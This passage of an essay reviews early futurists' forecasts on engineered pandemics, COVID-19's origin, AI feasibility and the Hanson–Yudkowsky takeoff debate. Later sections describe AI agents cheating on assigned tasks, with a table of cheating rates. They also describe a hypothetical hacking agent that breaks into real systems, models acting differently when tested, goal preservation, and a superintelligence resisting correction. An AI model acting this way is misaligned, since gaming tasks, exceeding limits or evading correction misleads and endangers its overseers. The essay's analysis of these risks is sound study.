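In 2002 Bostrom warned that a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic might create a "doomsday virus". It would be very deadly but slow to cause symptoms, so infected people would have plenty of time to pass it on.

Bostrom's main example was an unexpectedly lethal strain of mousepox, which Australian researchers created while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. Mousepox doesn't affect people but is related to smallpox. The new strain killed even vaccinated mice. Bostrom put their death rate at 50%, while *Dual-use decision making*, a later paper on research ethics, puts it at 100%. Either figure suggested that a similar change might help smallpox overcome the vaccine.

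The researchers published their results in 2001, and other scientists argued about whether they should have. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett, Anders Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute. The Australian government thought withholding the results was riskier, because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Critics thought publication could only help an attacker. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable, so nobody should have attempted the work. But the 2001 paper also prompted research on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

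Bostrom found it hard to see how open research could keep such findings secret, however dangerous they were, and he was right. In 2005 scientists published the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Kurzweil and Joy called this "extremely foolish" in a joint *New York Times* article. They argued that the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because an attacker would not need plutonium (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005). According to the Foresight Institute, they wanted international agreements to limit such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" for defences against viruses.

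Neither proposal prevented a dispute in 2011, when two teams made a dangerous bird flu virus more contagious among mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the work, but journals published both papers the following year. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could also make smallpox.

Secrecy also caused problems. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin, because they thought no antitoxin worked against it. This limited how many laboratories could study the toxin. When others received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Warnings can also prompt people to seek the weapons described. Lewis and colleagues cite a report that American concern about bioterrorism led al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

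The forecast that dangerous results would become public was correct. But no known attack has used any of these papers, and the harm that Bostrom, Kurzweil and Joy expected from publication has not happened so far.

### Why biology ranked below nanotechnology

Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first and an engineered disease fifth, although biologists could already alter viruses and nobody could build an assembler. He was ranking dangers by their chance of causing extinction. Machines that consumed the biosphere would kill everyone, but a virus would be unlikely to, because it needs living people to carry it, some people may be immune, and others live in remote places.

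The participants in the 2008 Oxford survey seem to have reasoned in the same way. They considered engineered pandemics and nanotech weapons equally likely to kill a billion people, but their answers suggest they thought about one in five engineered pandemics on that scale would kill everyone, compared with half of nanotech disasters. These are rough estimates, made by dividing the median probability of extinction from each danger by the median probability of a billion deaths.

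Bostrom also hoped that nanomedicine, the use of molecular machines inside the body, might eventually end worries about biological weapons, and Kurzweil expected much the same. On this view, engineered disease would be a danger only until nanotechnology matured. Nanotechnology did not arrive when they expected, so they were too optimistic about how long the danger would last.

The best defence against COVID-19 came from biology instead. Several of the vaccines used fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across, which count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but they contained nothing like the machines Bostrom had in mind.

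### A bet on a million casualties

The most precise forecast about engineered disease came from outside the network. In 2002 the Cambridge astrophysicist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". For the prediction to come true, the casualties had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about both organised terrorists and lone misfits like the people who write computer viruses.

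In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against Martin Rees's forecast, with the winnings going to charity. They describe the bet in a joint article, Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. The bet excluded natural pandemics. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reproduces the terms, which defined "bioerror" as an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. "Casualties" ideally included people who needed hospital treatment, so the forecast did not require a million deaths.

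Pinker, who had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease, argued that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, and that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. Rees replied that many years of steady progress can hide a growing chance of one enormous loss. Pinker's rule works well for dangers that stay the same from year to year, but much less well when the technology keeps getting cheaper, as it did here. Reading a human genome cost $3 billion in the first project and less than $1,000 by 2021.

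The bet came due in the first week of January 2021, during a pandemic that had easily passed the bet's threshold for casualties. Most experts then thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they agreed at once to wait for better evidence. The science writer Matt Ridley had expected Rees to pay, and thought that would be the wrong result. Rees and Pinker admitted they might never settle the bet, and they do not appear to have done so.

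### What COVID-19 can settle

The origin of the virus also affects how to judge the 2008 survey's forecasts, which gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing a million people before 2100 and an engineered one a 30% chance. A laboratory accident would not necessarily count as an engineered pandemic, because laboratories also store unaltered viruses collected from animals.

| Where the virus came from | Rees–Pinker bet | Natural pandemic forecast | Engineered pandemic forecast |
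|---|---|---|---|
| An infected animal, with no laboratory involved | Pinker wins | Happened | Open |
| A laboratory accident with an unaltered virus | Rees wins | Depends on what "natural" means | Open |
| A laboratory accident with an altered virus | Rees wins | Open | Happened |

The broadest scientific review came from 27 independent experts advising the World Health Organization (WHO). Their final report, which WHO (2025) announced in June, concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin. WHO kept every hypothesis open because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. The panel's chair called deliberate manipulation of the virus "largely unsupported", according to Health Policy Watch. In a 2026 *Nature* article, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*,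 23 of the 27 experts repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that nobody could be certain.

American intelligence agencies are divided over the origin of the COVID-19 virus. The FBI and the Department of Energy lean towards a laboratory accident, whereas five other bodies, including the National Intelligence Council, thought the virus had probably arisen naturally, according to IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci*. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but it had "low confidence" in that judgement and did not base it on new intelligence, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*.

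In June 2026 the departing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released files under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci had led the American institute for infectious disease research. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) found no document in the files that identified a virus from American-funded research as the source of the pandemic. The argument over secret records continued that November. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported a retired officer's claim that the government could release more of them.

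An animal origin is therefore the best-supported explanation, which makes Pinker the more likely winner. Someone less convinced might put the chance of a laboratory accident at 30%, and the chance that such an accident involved an altered virus at 50%. Those estimates imply a 15% chance that the engineered pandemic in the survey has already happened.

If the virus was natural, the Oxford participants were probably too optimistic about natural pandemics. Flu pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed around a million people or more. That was an average of one every 30 years over the 90 years before the survey. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 was about 95%, well above the 60% they gave. Better medicine might have justified a lower figure, but more air travel was a reason for a higher one.

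COVID-19 also showed how well a virus can spread before its carriers feel ill, which was one of the two traits of Bostrom's doomsday virus. Although it killed only a small share of the people it infected, WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists developed vaccines within a year, but by then the virus had reached nearly every country. A much deadlier virus would have frightened people into stricter precautions, so its death toll can't be estimated just by scaling up COVID-19's.

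### Few attacks, and small ones

In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had money, a sense of mission and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to attack people with two biological weapons, anthrax and botulinum toxin, caused no known deaths.

The deadliest known biological attack since then came in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American senators and journalists. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, who died before any trial. *Dual-use decision making* calls the investigation inconclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker had years of training and access to one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. Letters sent to American politicians in 2013 contained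 the poison ricin but killed nobody.

Rees and Pinker offer several reasons why there have been so few attacks. Governments and most terrorists have specific goals, and a contagious disease might come back and kill their own side. Very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, and only a small fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to make a dangerous virus. Larger groups have more skills, but their plots tend to fail because of mistakes, defections or surveillance. Lewis and colleagues add that attackers need money, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Even governments with weapons programmes struggled to spread very lethal toxins widely enough to cause mass casualties.

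These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they are less reassuring about the worst case because, as Rees pointed out, one competent loner could be enough to cause it.

The absence of such an event so far is also weak evidence against the survey's forecast. A 30% chance over 92 years is about 0.4% a year if the risk stays constant. At that rate, there was a 93% chance that nothing would happen between 2008 and 2026. Someone who expected the risk to rise over time would have put that chance even higher. The record counts more heavily against Rees, whose forecast covered only about 18 years.

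Accidents deserve more attention than the futurists gave them. The futurists moved accidental grey goo down their lists because careful engineers could prevent it, but the mousepox result was an accident. In 2007 a leak from the Pirbright research site in England caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. Imperiale and Casadevall observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate about risky biology had largely moved over the previous decade from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

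### Does AI make an attack easier?

Joy feared in 2000 that mass destruction would soon require only knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing that. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory working on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

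Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

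Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much difference AI would make. About 94% of the participants failed despite having the equipment, the materials and almost unlimited information, which is good evidence that knowledge alone was not enough. The result also counts against Rees's suggestion that millions of people might be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2020, but not against his lower figure of thousands, since many people have proper training.

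So few people succeeded in the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. The participants were beginners and the models are now well over a year old, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

AI helps much more with work that people can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have also outperformed the typical human expert at some tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. Most novices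 who tried the physical work lacked the practical skill for it, but that barrier will offer less protection if machines do more of the work.

AI companies set one safety threshold for models that could help people with modest training make known biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help make new and more dangerous weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the first kind of help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model.

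### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that the early rankings had left out. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through much of the living world.

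The warning about mirror bacteria is close to Drexler's fear of artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones, except that biologists would make them instead of mechanical engineers. If the warning is correct, Drexler was wrong about how they would be made but partly right about the harm. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Nobody knows how well one would survive outside a laboratory, and testing this by releasing one would be reckless.

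The group, which included researchers who had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Lewis and colleagues had recommended in 2018 that scientists look for hazards before starting an experiment. The mousepox researchers discovered the hazard after their experiment, when they could only decide whether to publish.

### Was biology ranked too low?

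Bostrom's ranking of an engineered virus as the fifth extinction risk was reasonable. Nothing since 2002 has shown that one could reach and kill everybody, and COVID-19 provides little evidence about a virus designed to do so. Mirror life is a stronger candidate because it could attack crops and wild plants as well as people. If further research supports the warning about mirror life, biology as a whole belongs higher on a list of extinction risks than Bostrom put it.

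The Oxford participants already thought an engineered pandemic was more likely to kill a million people than nanotech weapons or AI were. Some of them wanted a global body to govern biotechnology. The network's published lists gave a different impression because they focused on extinction.

The lists were also a poor guide to what was dangerous at the time. From 2002 to 2026 an engineered virus could have killed a great many people, while self-copying nanotechnology did not exist. Governments in those years should have put biology well ahead of nanotechnology, as Kurzweil did when he ranked the dangers by how soon they would arrive. Vaccines, disease monitoring and safer laboratories would have been useful even without an attack, because they also protect people from natural pandemics and accidents.

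## What did they get right and wrong about AI?

The futurists were right to treat general AI, software that can do almost any kind of intellectual work, as a serious prospect. The most confident of them expected it far too early and planned to write its code by hand. Engineers instead trained fairly simple programs on enormous amounts of human writing. The futurists feared harm from a machine pursuing a badly specified goal, and much smaller harms of this kind have since occurred.

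### A serious prospect

AI had a poor reputation in the 1990s because its early promises had failed. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, blamed slow computers. He quoted Moravec, who had noticed that research budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so for decades their programs ran at about a million operations per second, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. If he was right, the failures were little evidence of what AI could do on much faster computers.

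Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Moravec compared the retina with robot vision software and estimated only 10^14. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by October 2005, and the American machine Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Both forecasts were correct, although they only extended a trend across the computer industry.

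As of December 2026, AI can do much of the intellectual work that people do at computers. AI agents, which carry out a task step by step with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is still worse than people at some things, but the claim that general AI was feasible was correct if "general" means competent across a very wide range of work. Whether superintelligence is feasible is still an open question.

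The network deserves credit for paying attention to AI as well as for being right about feasibility. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) strongly criticises Yudkowsky's forecasts, but names him and Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising the concern about misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended).

### The dates

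In about 2001, Yudkowsky wrongly expected the Singularity Institute's small team to produce an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that Yudkowsky's predicted date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he used to imagine the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He also thought he had overestimated the computing power required by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs billions of them working at once to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. He now considered 2025 ridiculously late, though he warned Fehlinger not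 to count on the Singularity to get him out of his mortgage.

The next day another member, Samantha Atkins, wrote "Where is the beef?" and asked to see the project plans, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. He had not yet written down an architecture, raised the money or hired any engineers. He had brought his forecast forward by 17 years largely because of an idea, and his original date was closer to the truth.

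Others predicted later dates. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept that range and still thought a Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity to come by about 2045. *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical reply to his book, granted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but called it less likely than Kurzweil's admirers believed.

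Bostrom's 1998 paper made a case for superintelligence by 2033. Ten years later he added a note explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against it. He put the overall chance at less than 50%.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
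| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, Singularity by about 2045 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | By 2033, with a chance below 50% | Open |

The forecasts with the three later dates are still unresolved, but they look much better now than they did in 2010. Anyone could check the steady growth in computing power that Bostrom and Kurzweil relied on heavily, but Yudkowsky relied on his own understanding of how to build a mind, which nobody else could inspect.

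### Writing a mind by hand

In his plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the route that later worked. He wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original coding, and that a few simple principles would not be enough, even with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. He suspected that earlier researchers had believed in simple principles because their computers could not run anything else.

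Yudkowsky thought the best existing seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko solved problems using rules of thumb, which it could also change. It had done well at tasks as different as a war game and computer chip design. In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced his own design to the Extropians list in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), writing that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived."

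Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of that theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He thought that intelligence, like a body, depends on many specialised parts that work only together. He divided these parts into five levels, from lowest to highest: program code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers would design a crude version of every part, and the resulting "imbecilic" but complete mind would help them build the rest.

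He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a single equation might explain the motion of the planets. His targets included neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Their promoters boasted that they shared the brain's parallel architecture, and he replied that an earthworm's brain does too. He conceded that a neural network could learn any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power. That condition mattered more than he expected because computing power grew so much.

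Bostrom had already argued for nearly the opposite route. He cited an experiment in which scientists rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can likewise use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that much of the brain may be general-purpose learning machinery, and that as few as two or three learning rules might be enough. With a suitable starting structure, fast hardware and plenty of sensory input, a machine could then learn much as a child does.

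Bostrom was wrong about the learning rule. Backpropagation was, and still is, the usual way to train a neural network. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection slightly to reduce the error. Bostrom thought this worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and he doubted that anyone could supply detailed right answers outside a few specialised tasks. He hoped neuroscientists would discover better rules by about 2012.

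That year a program called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Its makers used backpropagation to train about 650,000 artificial neurons, and graphics chips let them finish in about a week. Language models removed Bostrom's other obstacle. Engineers train them to predict the next word in a text, and any text already contains the right answers.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a 2020 OpenAI paper that measured how size affects language models. Larger models predicted the next word better but needed more text to learn from. Details such as the network's depth or width made little difference within a wide range. This was close to the approach Yudkowsky had rejected, which combined a few simple principles with a great deal of hardware and data.

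Yudkowsky's defenders say that he never ruled out learning systems and mainly warned that they would be hard to make safe. That describes his later views better than the 2000 plan, which was a forecast about what would work. His forecast of how AI would be built was wrong. Bostrom's was largely right, although engineers needed much less help from neuroscience than he expected.

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan was right about the importance of programming as a market for AI. He proposed that it should be the first big one, beginning with an intelligent debugger. He argued that a programmer is like a blind painter, because no part of the human brain evolved to handle code. He expected companies to adopt AI because it made software cheaper, and their money to pay for better AI. Today AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and programming is one of its most important commercial uses. But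 after the Singularity Institute was founded, Yudkowsky decided that an AI industry might be unnecessary, because a small private team could build the seed AI alone.

The team also planned a programming language called Flare. Garfinkel quotes its documentation, which had a foreword titled "Earth Needs Flare". He knows of no promising later work that builds on Yudkowsky's designs from this period.

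### A brain in a box in a basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how AI would develop and how quickly in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. The collected debate runs to 741 pages. They mainly debated whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed the rest of the world, an event they called "FOOM".

Yudkowsky usually pictured this as "a brain in a box in a basement," a phrase he borrowed. In this scenario, a small team combines some deep new insights with other scientists' published work and works in private for a while. The resulting AI is clever enough to reprogram itself, which starts an intelligence explosion. Within weeks or even hours it is far more intelligent than anything else on Earth, and it soon invents things that would have taken people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

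Hanson asked whether this meant economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said it did not, except perhaps at the very end. He imagined that it would take some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and more afterwards.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect large gains in intelligence from small or simple causes. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the plan for a brain cannot be very long. Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced human intelligence. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have done no science, which suggested to him that a small change in design had made an enormous difference.

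Garfinkel found these reasons much too weak to support such an extreme forecast. He accepted that a short program might be enough for a human-level mind, but pointed out that such a program can still need a vast amount of computing power to learn. The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness, because human brains are about four times as large as theirs, and language models have since gained new abilities when engineers enlarged them without changing the basic design.

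Hanson thought a mind was powerful mainly because of what it knew. He expected superintelligences to get their abilities mostly from huge stores of knowledge and a lot of hardware, and only a little from clever new designs. He also expected AI projects to become more alike, as often happens with new technologies. Early cars came in many forms, including some that ran on steam, before manufacturers settled on a few that worked. Once AI systems had similar designs, their makers could share or sell improvements. Hanson thought growth might still be very fast, but that a whole economy of AIs and their owners would grow together.

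### Who came out better?

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored both men on the questions that events had made easiest to judge. The reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
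| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hardly at all | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Very little | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

After Eurisko, Lenat built Cyc, an enormous database of facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He thought it might be able to count and check some logic, but that it contained no knowledge of the real world. Cyc's makers now advertise 25 million entries and still have customers, but no leading AI system depends on those entries.

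Yudkowsky's worst mistake was about whether AIs could share what they learn. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would form their own private concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". But engineers can adapt a language model to handle images. They can also average the numbers that store what two versions of the same image generator have learned, and get a working mixture of the two. Bostrom had foreseen part of this in 1998, when he wrote that one AI could acquire another's skills by copying its connection strengths.

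Improvements have also spread between companies. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest public models from American companies, which is a small gap by the standards of Yudkowsky's scenario. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their true lead may be larger.

The last row of the table covers growth in computing power, which the reviewer thought might be the central trend in AI since about 2012. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. This strongly supported Hanson's claim that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously". But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*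 that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Yudkowsky was right that algorithms would matter, but a basement would have been a bad place to look for better ones, because researchers need large computers to find out which ideas work and then to train a model with them. He thought a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's. That may be true of the best possible program, since nobody knows how small such a program could be. But if training a model takes 10^25 operations, a computer with Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, 10^14 operations per second, would need about 3,000 years to train it.

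The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though a reader who weighed the questions differently might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky claims that he himself did better. He argues that the programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero mastered the game of Go far sooner than people who believed in gradual progress had expected. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, which fits badly with Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky's defenders add that short, general programs now do the work of whole fields of specialised software, which he would have predicted and Hanson would not.

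Neither man foresaw deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. Hanson correctly expected AI to need a great deal of knowledge, but he thought programs would be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, well before they could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky expected a design full of deep insights about the mind. The systems that worked have a simple, general design, which neither man expected, and they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for one another.

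On the main question, the evidence so far favours Hanson. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI made little difference to the world until one project suddenly took off. More than a billion people now use AI, several companies have systems of similar ability, and nobody has yet seen a sudden takeoff, or "FOOM". This is evidence against a sudden takeoff starting in a basement, but it does not rule out one in a large data centre later.

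### Can AI improve itself?

Whether an AI's self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first round raises the AI's score on some scale by 10 points. If each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off near 20 points. If each gains 20% more than the one before, the total reaches about 260 points after ten rounds and keeps growing faster. Nobody knows which of these invented cases is closer to the truth, or how long a round would take.

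AI now helps build AI by writing much of the leading companies' code, but people still choose much of the research direction. If writing code takes half the time of a research project, then even an AI that did it instantly would only double the project's speed. The overall speed depends on the parts that people still do, and it could change quickly once AI can do those too.

An AI might also need more computing power to keep improving. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that it would then have to rent, buy or hack other computers, which could take longer than rewriting its own code and would be easier to notice. It is still unknown whether an AI could improve itself within weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky claimed.

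### The machine with the wrong goal

In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to behave morally. Yudkowsky later agreed, and Bostrom's point became the basis of the network's warnings about AI. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

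Such a machine might not correct its goal as it became wiser. To explain why, Yudkowsky imagined someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he does not want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. A machine able to rewrite itself might protect its existing goals for the same reason, however bad they were. The goals of the first such machine could then determine everyone's future.

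An AI could also do harm while pursuing a task, even if it has no lasting goal to protect. For example, a company testing how well an AI agent can hack might tell the agent that everything is a simulation but mistakenly leave the test connected to the internet. The agent might then see signs that the computers it is attacking are real and break into them anyway.

This agent would resemble the machine in Bostrom's story in one respect, because it kept working towards the goal after it had good reason to stop. But people had asked it to hack and had wrongly told it that no real system was at risk. The break-in would therefore be evidence that it judged limits poorly, and much weaker evidence that it had lasting goals of its own.

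AI systems in 2026 do sometimes pursue a task in ways their makers did not want, and some cheat often. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to test how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
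| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A cheating agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the person wanted, as in the early story but on a very small scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models and cheated least, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. Training probably makes a large difference. A low score is less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested, because it might then behave differently elsewhere.

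The futurists' warning that an AI might pursue the wrong thing has held up better than their account of how that would happen. In Bostrom's example, people give the machine a goal and forget to mention something important. Modern developers instead train a model on examples and rewards, and the behaviour it learns may not carry over to situations that the training did not cover.

None of this tests the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. To do that, an AI would have to overpower human institutions and prevent people from correcting it, and no known system can do either. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who put it at 95% could both have expected AI agents to cheat and break rules in 2026, so that behavior gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

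## What did they do because of their ranking?

Yudkowsky acted on his ranking more directly than anyone else. He believed nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless a superintelligence prevented it, so he set out to build one as fast as possible. He kept to that plan until late 2002, when he decided rushing was too dangerous. Others drafted safety rules for assemblers, studied how governments might control them, or asked scientists to give up the research.

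### The race against "nanowar"

Yudkowsky put numbers on the argument in a message to the Extropians list in March 1999. Another member, den Otter, quoted it in a reply on 25 March. In the quoted passages, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", along with these dates:

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War fought with nanotechnology ("nanowar") | 2003 | Before 2015 |
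| A seed AI becomes a superintelligence | 2006 | 2020 |
| An enhanced human becomes a superintelligence | 2025 | 2040 |

The war comes first in both columns. By his own dates, humanity would survive only if the AI came early or the war came late, and enhanced humans would arrive far too late to help. He therefore told the list that he could not be picky about which kind of Singularity he accepted.

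In this message, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving everything, including superintelligence, at 30%. Some later retellings misreport this as a forecast that nanotechnology alone had a 70% chance of causing extinction. In a message that Billy Brown quoted the next day, Yudkowsky called how a superintelligence would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought the superintelligence route was about ten times as likely to end well as all the others combined.

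The two messages together give a rough breakdown. If the total chance of survival was 30%, about 27 points came from a kind superintelligence and 3 from everything else. If a superintelligence was equally likely to be kind or hostile, a hostile one would account for another 27 points. That leaves about 43 points for nanotechnology, nuclear war and all other causes. In January he had left AI off his list of likely killers, but by March his figures implied that it made up more than a third of the danger.

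Den Otter thought this ranking was backwards and that superintelligence was the greater danger. He described nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and a superintelligence as something close to a god. He wanted to escape to Mars and delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become a superintelligence himself.

Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony was impractical, and that if only one person could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else. He argued that a superintelligence might be kind, whereas goo would certainly not spare anyone. He concluded that people should build an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. Den Otter's alternative was selfish and probably unworkable, but Yudkowsky later agreed with den Otter about which danger was greater.

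### A plan with a deadline

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote over the following months, turned the argument into a programme of work. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He chose 2010 as the date for finishing a seed AI because he considered it the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, though he admitted it was not the most likely completion date.

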